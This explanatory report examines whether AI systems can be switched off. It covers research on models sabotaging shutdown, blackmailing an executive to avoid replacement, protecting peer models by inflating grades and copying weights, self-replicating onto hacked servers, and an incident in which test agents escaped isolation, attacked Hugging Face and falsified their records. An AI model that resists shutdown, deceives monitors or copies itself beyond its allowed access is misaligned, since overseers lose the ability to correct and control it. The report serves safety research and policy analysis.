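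*The Law of Stop* says the study ran more than 100,000 trials and reports a higher peak, with some models sabotaging the shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction to allow it. The position of the instruction may explain the difference. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication by a participant in an AI safety course, notes that models in the original study resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt than in the user's message. That is awkward because the system prompt holds a developer's standing rules, so a company would naturally put a rule about shutdown there.

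### Unclear instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) argues that the models' instructions didn't make clear which took priority. The researchers rebuilt the maths task and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each of five conditions. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately did what the shutdown required.

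| Condition | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No advance word about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request arrives after the task is finished | 100% |

Many of the failures weren't sabotage. When the model had no advance word of the shutdown, it often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. When it had an advance instruction, its failures ranged from looking through files to interfering with the shutdown program, and in its written reasoning it always mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. BlueDot's replication found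 that o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none with Google DeepMind's.

Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the researchers don't claim their wording would work elsewhere. When they tried Palisade's own clarified instructions, some resistance remained. A developer could easily choose the less effective wording without knowing it.

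Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that the experiment is evidence of a risk of accidents, and only weak evidence that models pursue aims of their own. A commenter on their post objected that a model can be worrying without a survival drive. The commenter argued that a model that blocks a shutdown because it would end its task is reasoning just like Russell's coffee robot, and that no list of instructions can forbid every harmful step that might help with a task. Another participant replied that the experiment shows only how models treat the task in front of them, and gives no reason to think training has made them protect themselves in general. Schlatter and his colleagues don't claim that it has, and they titled the 2026 version of their paper *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*.

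### Facing replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested models under much harsher conditions. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. A model could learn from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that day. The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail seemed the only way to stop him.

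They then varied the model's motive. In some runs it had an assigned goal, such as promoting American interests, that conflicted with the firm's new direction and that its replacement wouldn't share. In others it had no assigned goal, and the emails said the replacement had the same priorities but performed better. In a separate scenario, the model faced a conflict over goals but no threat of replacement, and had a chance to leak confidential documents to a rival firm. Each figure below comes from 100 runs.

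| Model | Blackmail, with replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leak, with conflicting goals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

No model resorted to blackmail when there was neither a threat nor a conflict. GPT-4.1 behaved as if only its assigned goal mattered, but Claude Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail even when a better model with the same priorities was going to replace it. In such runs, models sometimes reasoned that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it. At other times they distrusted the emails about the replacement or simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects a combination of causes.

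Directly instructing Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In a variant that Anthropic calls extremely contrived, most of the models whose results it reported sometimes cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

These rates are very weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two of Anthropic's own models misbehave more, and had deliberately closed off honest alternatives. They knew of no such case in a real deployment at the time. The experiments do show that models from every developer tested could still behave this way after the safety training of 2025.

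### Another model's shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether eight models would do their jobs if the result was another model's shutdown. In some scenarios, the model had to grade another model's work, which was so poor that an honest grade would lead to that model's shutdown. In others, it had to move or delete files on a server that held the other model's weights. The model was also told that the two had worked together before and that their record was good, mixed or bad.

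All eight models sometimes protected each other without being asked to. They inflated grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied the weights elsewhere, or behaved properly only while they thought people were monitoring them. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model with a good record in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and called the shutdown unethical.

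Protecting the other model meant doing the task badly, so a determination to finish the task can't explain this behavior. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts didn't stress the importance of the assigned goal and that her team doesn't know why the models act this way. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training text, and safety training that taught too broad an idea of harm.

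*Peer-preservation in LLMs* independently replicated the study on five of the models, with 50 runs per condition, and confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When the original team reran that model with the same setup, their results also changed, possibly because Google had changed the model. The replication also replaced the threatened model with a human employee who would lose their job, and the models protected the person about as much, so loyalty among machines is an unlikely explanation. Confusion about the instructions is also unlikely, at least for Kimi K2.5, because in 99% of the cases where it misbehaved, its reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification.

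Models also protected themselves more when another model was involved. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when it knew of a peer and in 1% when it didn't. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found increases from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Tests of a model working alone may therefore miss much of the problem in companies where agents work in groups or supervise one another.

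### Ordinary work

Models released in 2026 have generally stopped when told to in more ordinary settings. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents doing programming jobs and observed how seven models responded. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its real operator. Across 63,000 tests on three collections of jobs, the models failed to stop in 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of tests, depending on the collection.

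The team also ran smaller tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid a false stop request in the files an agent was reading. The table gives the results for command-line jobs, the collection with the most failures.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | False requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
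| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without the signature check, a model has no reliable way to tell whether a message comes from its operator or an attacker. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the false requests but also many real ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most requests of both kinds. Signatures largely removed this trade-off for Fable 5, though 32 false requests per model is a small sample.

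Some models kept working after confirming that a shutdown request was genuine. This accounted for 61% of the failures in recordings of real developers' sessions. The models often wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. After receiving a message that it had almost used up its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 replied that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. But in 18.5% of the failures in developers' sessions, the model accepted the shutdown and only chose the option to postpone it.

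The method tests how a model responds to a stop request, but not whether the model would try to prevent one. A model that had persuaded its operator never to send the request would therefore get a perfect score.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on the same seven computing jobs in an isolated environment. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one job, the model had to save a training run before a cost limit ended it, and could disable the shutdown controls instead of asking for an extension. Other shortcuts involved taking money or computing time. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models were responsible for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

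Blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Higher stakes and what the researchers call existential framing made almost no difference. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18. Kahn describes a similar result, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, in which scheming to avoid shutdown nearly disappeared when the prompt didn't emphasise the assigned goal. Companies' real prompts hardly ever include that emphasis.

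### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the blackmail scenario was real, the model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it judged the scenario real and 6.5% of those where it judged it a test. If those stated judgments reflect what the model believed, tests underestimate the danger. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the maths experiment suggests the opposite. It wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of its failures when it had no advance warning of a shutdown, and in 89% when it had been told to allow one. A model that treats the notice as a puzzle may try to get round it for that reason, in which case the test exaggerates the danger.

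A similar doubt is that the models may have been role-playing. An affair, an urgent deadline and a convenient secret resemble the plot of a thriller, and a model trained on fiction may just continue the story. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues avoided invented characters for this reason, and only 11 of their 1,680 runs showed clear signs that a model had recognised a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how much their transcripts looked like tests. The developers' sessions scored 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as transcripts of genuine use. The failures in those sessions are harder to dismiss as a response to an artificial setting, but they are also much rarer than those in the dramatic experiments.

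### Survival or the task?

A tendency to keep working on a task explains most of the results from the maths experiment and from ordinary work. Models stopped when the task was over or when the instructions clearly put shutdown first, and threats to their existence had little effect. This tendency doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4 resisted being replaced by a model with the same priorities, or why models protected each other even when this hurt their work. A wish to survive might explain Claude Opus 4's resistance, but nobody has distinguished it from faulty reasoning or role-play.

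Why a model resists shutdown matters a great deal to developers, because if it is only trying to finish its work, clearer instructions, signed requests and a way to report problems can help. The reason matters less to someone who has just pressed the switch, since the system keeps running either way. An agent that looks after a company's computers also always has unfinished work, unlike a model working through a list of maths problems.

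Small failure rates can matter too when many copies are running. If GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.3% rate held for the 10,000 or so agents that a megawatt might support, about 30 would carry on after a request to stop. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model's resistance has no effect until the surrounding program executes its output. An operator who controls that program can therefore still stop these agents by having it reject every further command after a shutdown order.

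## Could copies keep running on other machines?

An operator can reject an agent's commands or cut its power only on machines the operator controls. A model is a file, so a copy on somebody else's server keeps running after the original is shut down. Disconnecting a known site would still remove one group of copies and the chips they were using. But the surviving copies could replace them, so people would have to find every copy that could make more.

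### What a copy needs

To keep a copy running elsewhere, an AI system needs four things:

- its own weights, or another model capable enough to carry on its work
- a machine whose chips have enough memory to run that model
- money to rent the machine, or stolen access to it
- some way to keep the machine's owner, the cloud company and the police from noticing

AI companies guard the weights of their best models, but anyone can download an openly released one. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. An agent built on a closed model could pass its instructions and notes to an open model on another machine, without copying its own weights. Strictly speaking, the result would be a different AI system with the same assignment, and probably a less capable one, but it would survive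 a shutdown of the company's servers.

The forum post *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents that spread by copying their instructions, memory and program to a new machine, but not the model's weights. They rely on a model hosted elsewhere. The copied files are small, but whoever hosts the model can stop all the agents by closing their accounts. The post also mentions Moltbunker, a project that claims to let agents copy themselves across a network that no one person controls. The post says Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working version could plausibly appear within a year.

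A system that couldn't access its own weights might try to train a successor instead. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small language models can reproduce in several ways, including by training a new model on their own output. He considers this method technically and economically infeasible for large models at present.

Hardware is the hardest of the four requirements to meet. A typical computer virus takes up a few megabytes and runs on ordinary computers, whereas a large language model needs specialised chips that few internet-facing servers have. How much this matters depends on the model's size. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran the table's first two models, both from Alibaba's open Qwen family, on the chips shown. The third row is for a hypothetical model with 3 trillion parameters, compressed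 to four bits each.

| Model | Size of weights | Chips | Transfer at 100 megabits per second | Transfer at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | about 54 GB | 1 A100 | 1.2 hours | 7 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 2 H100s | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes |
| 3 trillion parameters | 1,500 GB | at least 19 H100s | 33 hours | 3.3 hours |

An A100 is an older Nvidia chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Air and colleagues add that the smallest model is small enough to run on a top consumer graphics card. As small models improve, the set of machines that could host a useful copy therefore grows from a limited number of AI servers towards millions of home computers.

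### From separate skills to working copies

AISI separately tests the skills an AI would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining computing power. The best models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. Air and colleagues report that on RepliBench, AISI's main set of these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more than 50% chance of success in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, given ten attempts at each task.

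AISI observed these gains only in controlled, simplified environments. It judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers (quoted in Transformer, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*). *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) also found that models had trouble keeping copies running, because they lost track of earlier information and coordinated poorly in groups.

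Air and colleagues at Palisade Research then tested whether a model could complete every step in sequence. Each model had to break into a vulnerable server and start a working copy of an AI system there. The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
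| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open model | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open model | 33% |

GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, which lowered its overall success rate to 15%. The Qwen models copied their own weights, but the Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs and installed those of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% therefore measures how well Claude Opus 4.6 can set up an open model on a stolen machine, not whether it could escape from Anthropic.

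Some of the copies made further copies. In one demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland and then to India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, before the researchers stopped it. In a larger series of tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third, each on a different target.

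These targets were much easier than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where real applications rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack and made sure that machine had suitable chips. They didn't test whether the agent could find such machines on the open internet, which they think would probably be the main bottleneck.

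The results also don't show that a model would try to copy itself without being told to. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by December 2025. Models have made such attempts in experiments designed to provoke them. Air and colleagues cite one in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, after researchers had trained it on documents about plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. But a takeover attempt could also begin with a criminal or a government instructing an open model to spread.

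### Would the copies multiply or die out?

A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists apply the same test to a disease. The number depends on three quantities:

new copies per copy = time before removal ÷ time per attempt × success rate

Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes in their tests, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. The table combines these figures with some assumed ones.

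| Time before removal | Time to find a suitable machine and attack it | Success rate | New copies per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 hour | 6% | 14 |
| 10 hours | 1 hour | 6% | 0.6 |
| 10 days | 1 week | 33% | 0.5 |
| 10 days | 1 week | 81% | 1.2 |

Even an unreliable model spreads quickly when there are plenty of targets and defenders are slow. All but the most skilled models die out if suitable machines are scarce or defenders remove copies within hours. Success rates would probably be lower on real servers, because they have defences.

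The sceptical case rests largely on that scarcity. AI chips are expensive, so their owners tend to notice when someone else is using them, whereas the owner of an infected laptop may not. Renting one A100 chip would cost roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year, and every payment leaves a record that investigators can follow. Cloud companies can also demand proof of identity. The largest models' weights take hours to transfer, which gives defenders a chance to spot the traffic. And if governments handled new chips more and more carefully, escaped copies would fall further behind the systems that companies and governments run legally.

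Some of these obstacles are weaker than they look. Checking everyone who rents a server with eight AI chips would be a large job because there are so many legitimate customers. Air and colleagues point out that AI companies routinely move huge files and start new model servers, so a copy doing the same might not stand out. People could also help an escaped system. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might find refuge in a rogue state's data centre, where it wouldn't need to hide from the owner. They expect a system smarter than people to arrange this before its operators noticed anything.

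A large, hidden population of frontier models seems unlikely on the evidence so far, because each copy would need a lot of scarce hardware. A persistent population of small open models is easier to imagine. These models could do serious damage through fraud and hacking, but they would need to become much more capable or get much better hardware to threaten a takeover.

### What has changed since 2024

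In November 2024, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which agents acquire their own money and computing power, multiply and evade shutdown. They thought that online fraud might pay for the hardware, and that authorities would struggle to find agents scattered over many hidden clusters.

No model had then completed the whole process, and Air and colleagues believe theirs were the first to do so. It is harder to say how far models are from surviving in the wild. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *algorithmic perfection* says METR believes an agent would need a time horizon of at least 40 hours, meaning that it could complete half of the tasks that take a person that long. Even if this second-hand account is right, agents might soon reach that threshold. Air and colleagues cite METR's finding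 that time horizons double roughly every four months, and at that rate an agent would go from 10 hours to 40 in eight months. The same participant hopes that the necessary skills require very large models, which would delay the spread of small ones.

As models got better at copying themselves, AI companies removed this ability from the lists of dangers that trigger their strictest precautions. Anthropic's safety policy originally required stronger safeguards for any model capable of autonomous replication. By late 2024 the policy treated the ability only as a checkpoint, and the 2026 version drops it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a model's release. The companies may have had good reasons, since replication does little harm by itself.

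METR has also studied copies that never leave the company. In early 2026 it assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that training rewards agents for convincing people they have solved a problem, and that METR saw them cheat routinely on its hardest tasks. Such an agent might take extra computing power just to get a better score, even if it has no wish to survive.

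A rogue agent inside an AI company has the weights and chips within reach, and the company pays the bills, so the agent only has to stay unnoticed. But the owner of the building it runs in can cut the power, so an ordinary off-switch works best against this kind of rogue copy.

### Three ways to act everywhere at once

If copies had spread around the world, switching off buildings one at a time might be too slow. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. It assumes an extreme case, in which the AI system can survive without human maintainers and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Today's models are far from this case because they rely on people to keep the hardware working.

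The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground to produce electromagnetic pulses, which can damage electronics. Each explosion would expose only about 100,000 square kilometres to a strong pulse. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the pulse's strength to a tenth, and large data centres may be similarly well shielded. The attack could therefore spare many of the AI's chips while wrecking the power grids that people depend on. Other nuclear powers might also mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that this option is viable and says that cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region would be better wherever people know the targets.

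Shutting down the internet would be less violent but very hard to do completely. The easiest method would be to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, as stored copies of the addresses expired, but an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Governments could also try to stop the largest networks from routing traffic, though many of those are outside the United States. Another option would be to disconnect the places where networks physically meet, but there are more than 1,000 of these exchanges, as well as more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites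 and private links would remain.

Shutting down the internet would slow the copies' spread and make it harder for them to cooperate, but it wouldn't remove any of them, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services and industrial control systems.

The third option is to release an opposing AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would multiply across the same machines and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. Another, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find the copies and delete them. Releasing an opposing AI would do less damage than the other options, and Vermeer considers it relatively more likely to work, though highly speculative. A hunter constrained enough to stay under human control might lose to an unconstrained opponent, but a hunter without constraints could become a second rogue AI. The hunter's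 main advantage is that people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue copies would have to run on whatever chips they could find.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. However, he considered only what one country could do suddenly, and he expects that countries with an agreed plan could act locally and quickly, with less damage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise that rehearsed some officials' roles. Participants played the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue agents.

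### Containment and dormant copies

Gruetzemacher sorts the measures for containing an AI system by how much infrastructure people would have to restrict:

- Class 0 goes no further than one data centre. Its measures include closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and using another AI against the rogue one.
- Class 1 shuts down computing clusters or whole cloud regions, cuts network connections and disables robots.
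- Class 2 shuts down power and production on a large scale.

He expects a big jump between the first two classes, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three. Class 1 measures could work well during any short period after an escape when a highly capable system still depends on computers that people can identify. They work less well against what he calls a swarm, a large number of modestly capable agents spread over cloud servers and consumer devices, because the authorities can't easily target all the machines.

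Class 2 would reach many of those machines, but he would allow it only with extremely high confidence that the threat is real and approval from the highest political level. He acknowledges that such confidence may be unlikely to come quickly. Leaders would therefore find Class 2, the measure that could stop the widest spread of copies, the hardest to order in time.

Even successful containment only stops the copies from acting freely. When people restore the power and the networks, ordinary software starts up again, and the rogue copies may start with it. A system could also plan its restart in advance. Gruetzemacher imagines one that has hidden pieces of its weights on many home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects that people are lifting the restrictions, it restarts the system, now with information about why its last attempt failed. He concedes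 that a model spread over home devices might run extremely slowly. But it would need to run that way only until it found a proper server.

Gruetzemacher therefore separates containment from neutralisation, which means removing the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions. Data centres could restart in a "safe mode" that runs only diagnostics until inspectors have checked them. Hunter AI might be more useful at this stage than during the emergency, because people would have more time to use it carefully. The surest methods are to replace the affected computers and network equipment, or to leave them disconnected indefinitely. He doubts that people would accept either method unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival, since they would see no sign of a hidden system.

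Nobody can search every disk in the world, so it is more practical to keep stored copies from reaching hardware that can run them. A dormant copy needs no electricity, but it needs suitable chips to run again. Registers of chips, and chips that stop working without a valid licence, would therefore do more to keep dormant copies from restarting than another power cut. These measures would be least effective against small models, which could restart on a home graphics card that no register covers.

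## Would people notice the danger and agree to act in time?

Power cuts, chip licences and emergency buttons help only if somebody decides to use them, and Norbert Wiener worried in 1960 that people would decide too late. The delay before a shutdown has four parts:

time to stop = time to notice + time to confirm + time to decide + time to carry out

People have to see a sign of trouble, work out what it means, and agree that it justifies a shutdown. Then they have to stop the right machines, which is the only step a better off-switch shortens.

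### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computers. In its test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a hidden code. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some may be impossible. The company had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. It relied on isolation instead, intending each agent to work alone and without open internet access.

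Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave one another messages in a software store they all used, and they got onto the internet through it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already found a way to work out the hidden codes. But they believed an automated judge would read the records of their work and reject any code obtained by cheating, and they hoped to find clues about how to fool it. OpenAI wasn't using such a judge, so the agents could have passed by handing in the codes.

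| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents' messages, but they advise that stopping the test isn't required |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over the software store. They rebuild it and resume testing |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop running at once |
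| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI, which begins stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI didn't knowingly stop the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, and the eleven that METR ranked as the main coordinators had all stopped by early that morning. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but doesn't know which one. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, some of them noted that their stolen passwords had stopped working and decided to wait.

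### Where the time went

The agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. OpenAI's next alert came more than eight days later, at 12:03 on 19 July, and was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating that attack, staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

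The victim was much faster than the operator, and shut the agents out within three days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits language models that sort through its security records for signs of an attack. Other AI agents then took hours, instead of the usual days, to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. But the commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused to help, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company had to switch to an open model on its own computers.

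OpenAI had noticed trouble much earlier, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. On 27 June, its staff noticed unusual activity and traced it to the right test, so the failure was in deciding how to respond. Strange behaviour was probably easy to dismiss in a test of hacking skills. The company acted on 5 July, but the leaders handling incidents didn't realise how much the agents' cooperation mattered. OpenAI closed the known routes and let testing resume on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight.

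On Sunday 19 July, staff began stopping the test five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. That isn't slow for people on a Sunday, but within three hours of the alert, agents had read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. During the Hugging Face attack, agents took less than 13 hours to go from running their first command on one server to controlling several groups of servers.

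Confirming what agents have done can take longer still. METR's three investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words long. This was too much to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. The model had taken part in the attack, and it made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but say they might not have detected a lie. People who need AI systems to explain an emergency will need some reason to trust the explanation.

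In some ways this was an easy case. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, since they were mainly trying to fool the automated judge. They weren't trying to seize power or survive a shutdown either. People would presumably have taken longer to notice a system that was hiding from them. But the test had reduced safeguards, and OpenAI says the protections on its commercial products would have flagged much of what the agents did.

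People outside the company may not hear about an incident until much later, and officials can't act on it before then, even if they have excellent legal powers. In a case involving a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, months passed between the access and the notification.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for checking whether an alarm is false mainly speeds up the decision on whether to stop a test. Somebody now has to justify continuing the test, rather than stopping it as before. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a problem, so the whole process should take about an hour. It is building tools to stop every test of a given kind at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alarm.

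An hour would be fast enough if OpenAI is right that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this judgement, and METR's investigation didn't cover the new measures. The rule also depends on what staff count as a false alarm. On 27 June, the alert was accurate, but staff had an innocent-sounding explanation for it.

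Reading the agents' written reasoning may give monitors only a temporary advantage. METR found that agents put a lot of effort into falsifying the records of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, perhaps because they thought the judge wouldn't read it. About 7% of the records METR examined contained falsified results, all apparently from small trials of the technique. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the records its monitors ultimately see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. This matters because a monitor that reads false records may never raise an alarm.

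### Do developers stop?

In July, OpenAI paused some of its security tests after the outage, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack, along with models derived from it. It also moved the stored copies to restricted storage. Nobody had ordered these steps, so they are evidence against the strongest version of a common objection to relying on developers, that competition will keep them from ever stopping.

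The second pause was much more useful than the first. The first lasted about two days and ended before the company understood what the agents had been doing. The second came after the company had traced the attack, and it covered the model as well as the software the agents had broken into. A pause gives people time to investigate, but it achieves little if they restart once they have fixed the most obvious fault.

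Even the second pause was less disruptive than withdrawing a product, because only a small number of OpenAI's researchers used the model and the company had never meant to release it. Finding and shutting down the last running version still took until 29 July, ten days after the alert, even though it was on the company's own computers and no copies were hidden elsewhere.

One of METR's investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. Warnings like this can shorten the next delay, because staff who have seen one attack will recognise another more quickly. But the same staff had seen the outage of 4 July a week before the attack, so a warning also has to change what people do.

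### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

A researcher who discussed this problem with officials at the UK Foreign Office listed six properties that can make any system hard to switch off:

- **Rapidity.** The system gains power faster than people can react.
- **Imperceptibility.** People don't notice its growing power, or don't recognise that its aims are harmful.
- **Robustness.** It has no single point of failure, so switching off one part leaves the rest running.
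- **Dependence.** Other things that people value would stop working without it.
- **Defence.** It can deter or repel an attempt to switch it off, with weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection.
- **Expansion.** It copies itself or grows, so people have more and more to switch off.

Any one of the six can be sufficient if a system has enough of it. The first two add together, because the later people notice a danger, the faster they have to react. On Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's agents acted too fast and drew too little notice for OpenAI to respond.

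Some of these properties require a very capable system, but developers create others for ordinary commercial reasons. They build in backup power and spare servers because customers dislike interruptions. They also want customers to rely on their products. The researcher therefore expected dependence to be the first serious obstacle, and thought emotional dependence would matter as well as economic dependence. People who regard an AI system as a friend may oppose switching it off even if they could easily do without its services.

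### When people depend on the system

A hypothetical hospital has 20 radiologists who each read 30 scans a day, or 600 in all. The hospital buys an AI system that reads the scans first. Eight radiologists can now check 75 scans each a day, and over several years the other twelve leave. If the hospital then has to switch the system off, the eight can read only 240 scans a day, leaving 360 unread. After a week, the backlog is 2,520 scans. Some of the patients waiting will have cancers or internal bleeding that nobody has found.

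The switch still works, but using it now would harm patients. When the system was new, the hospital could have returned to its old way of working within hours. Now it would have to recruit twelve specialists, who take years to train, while every other hospital with the same system was trying to hire such specialists too.

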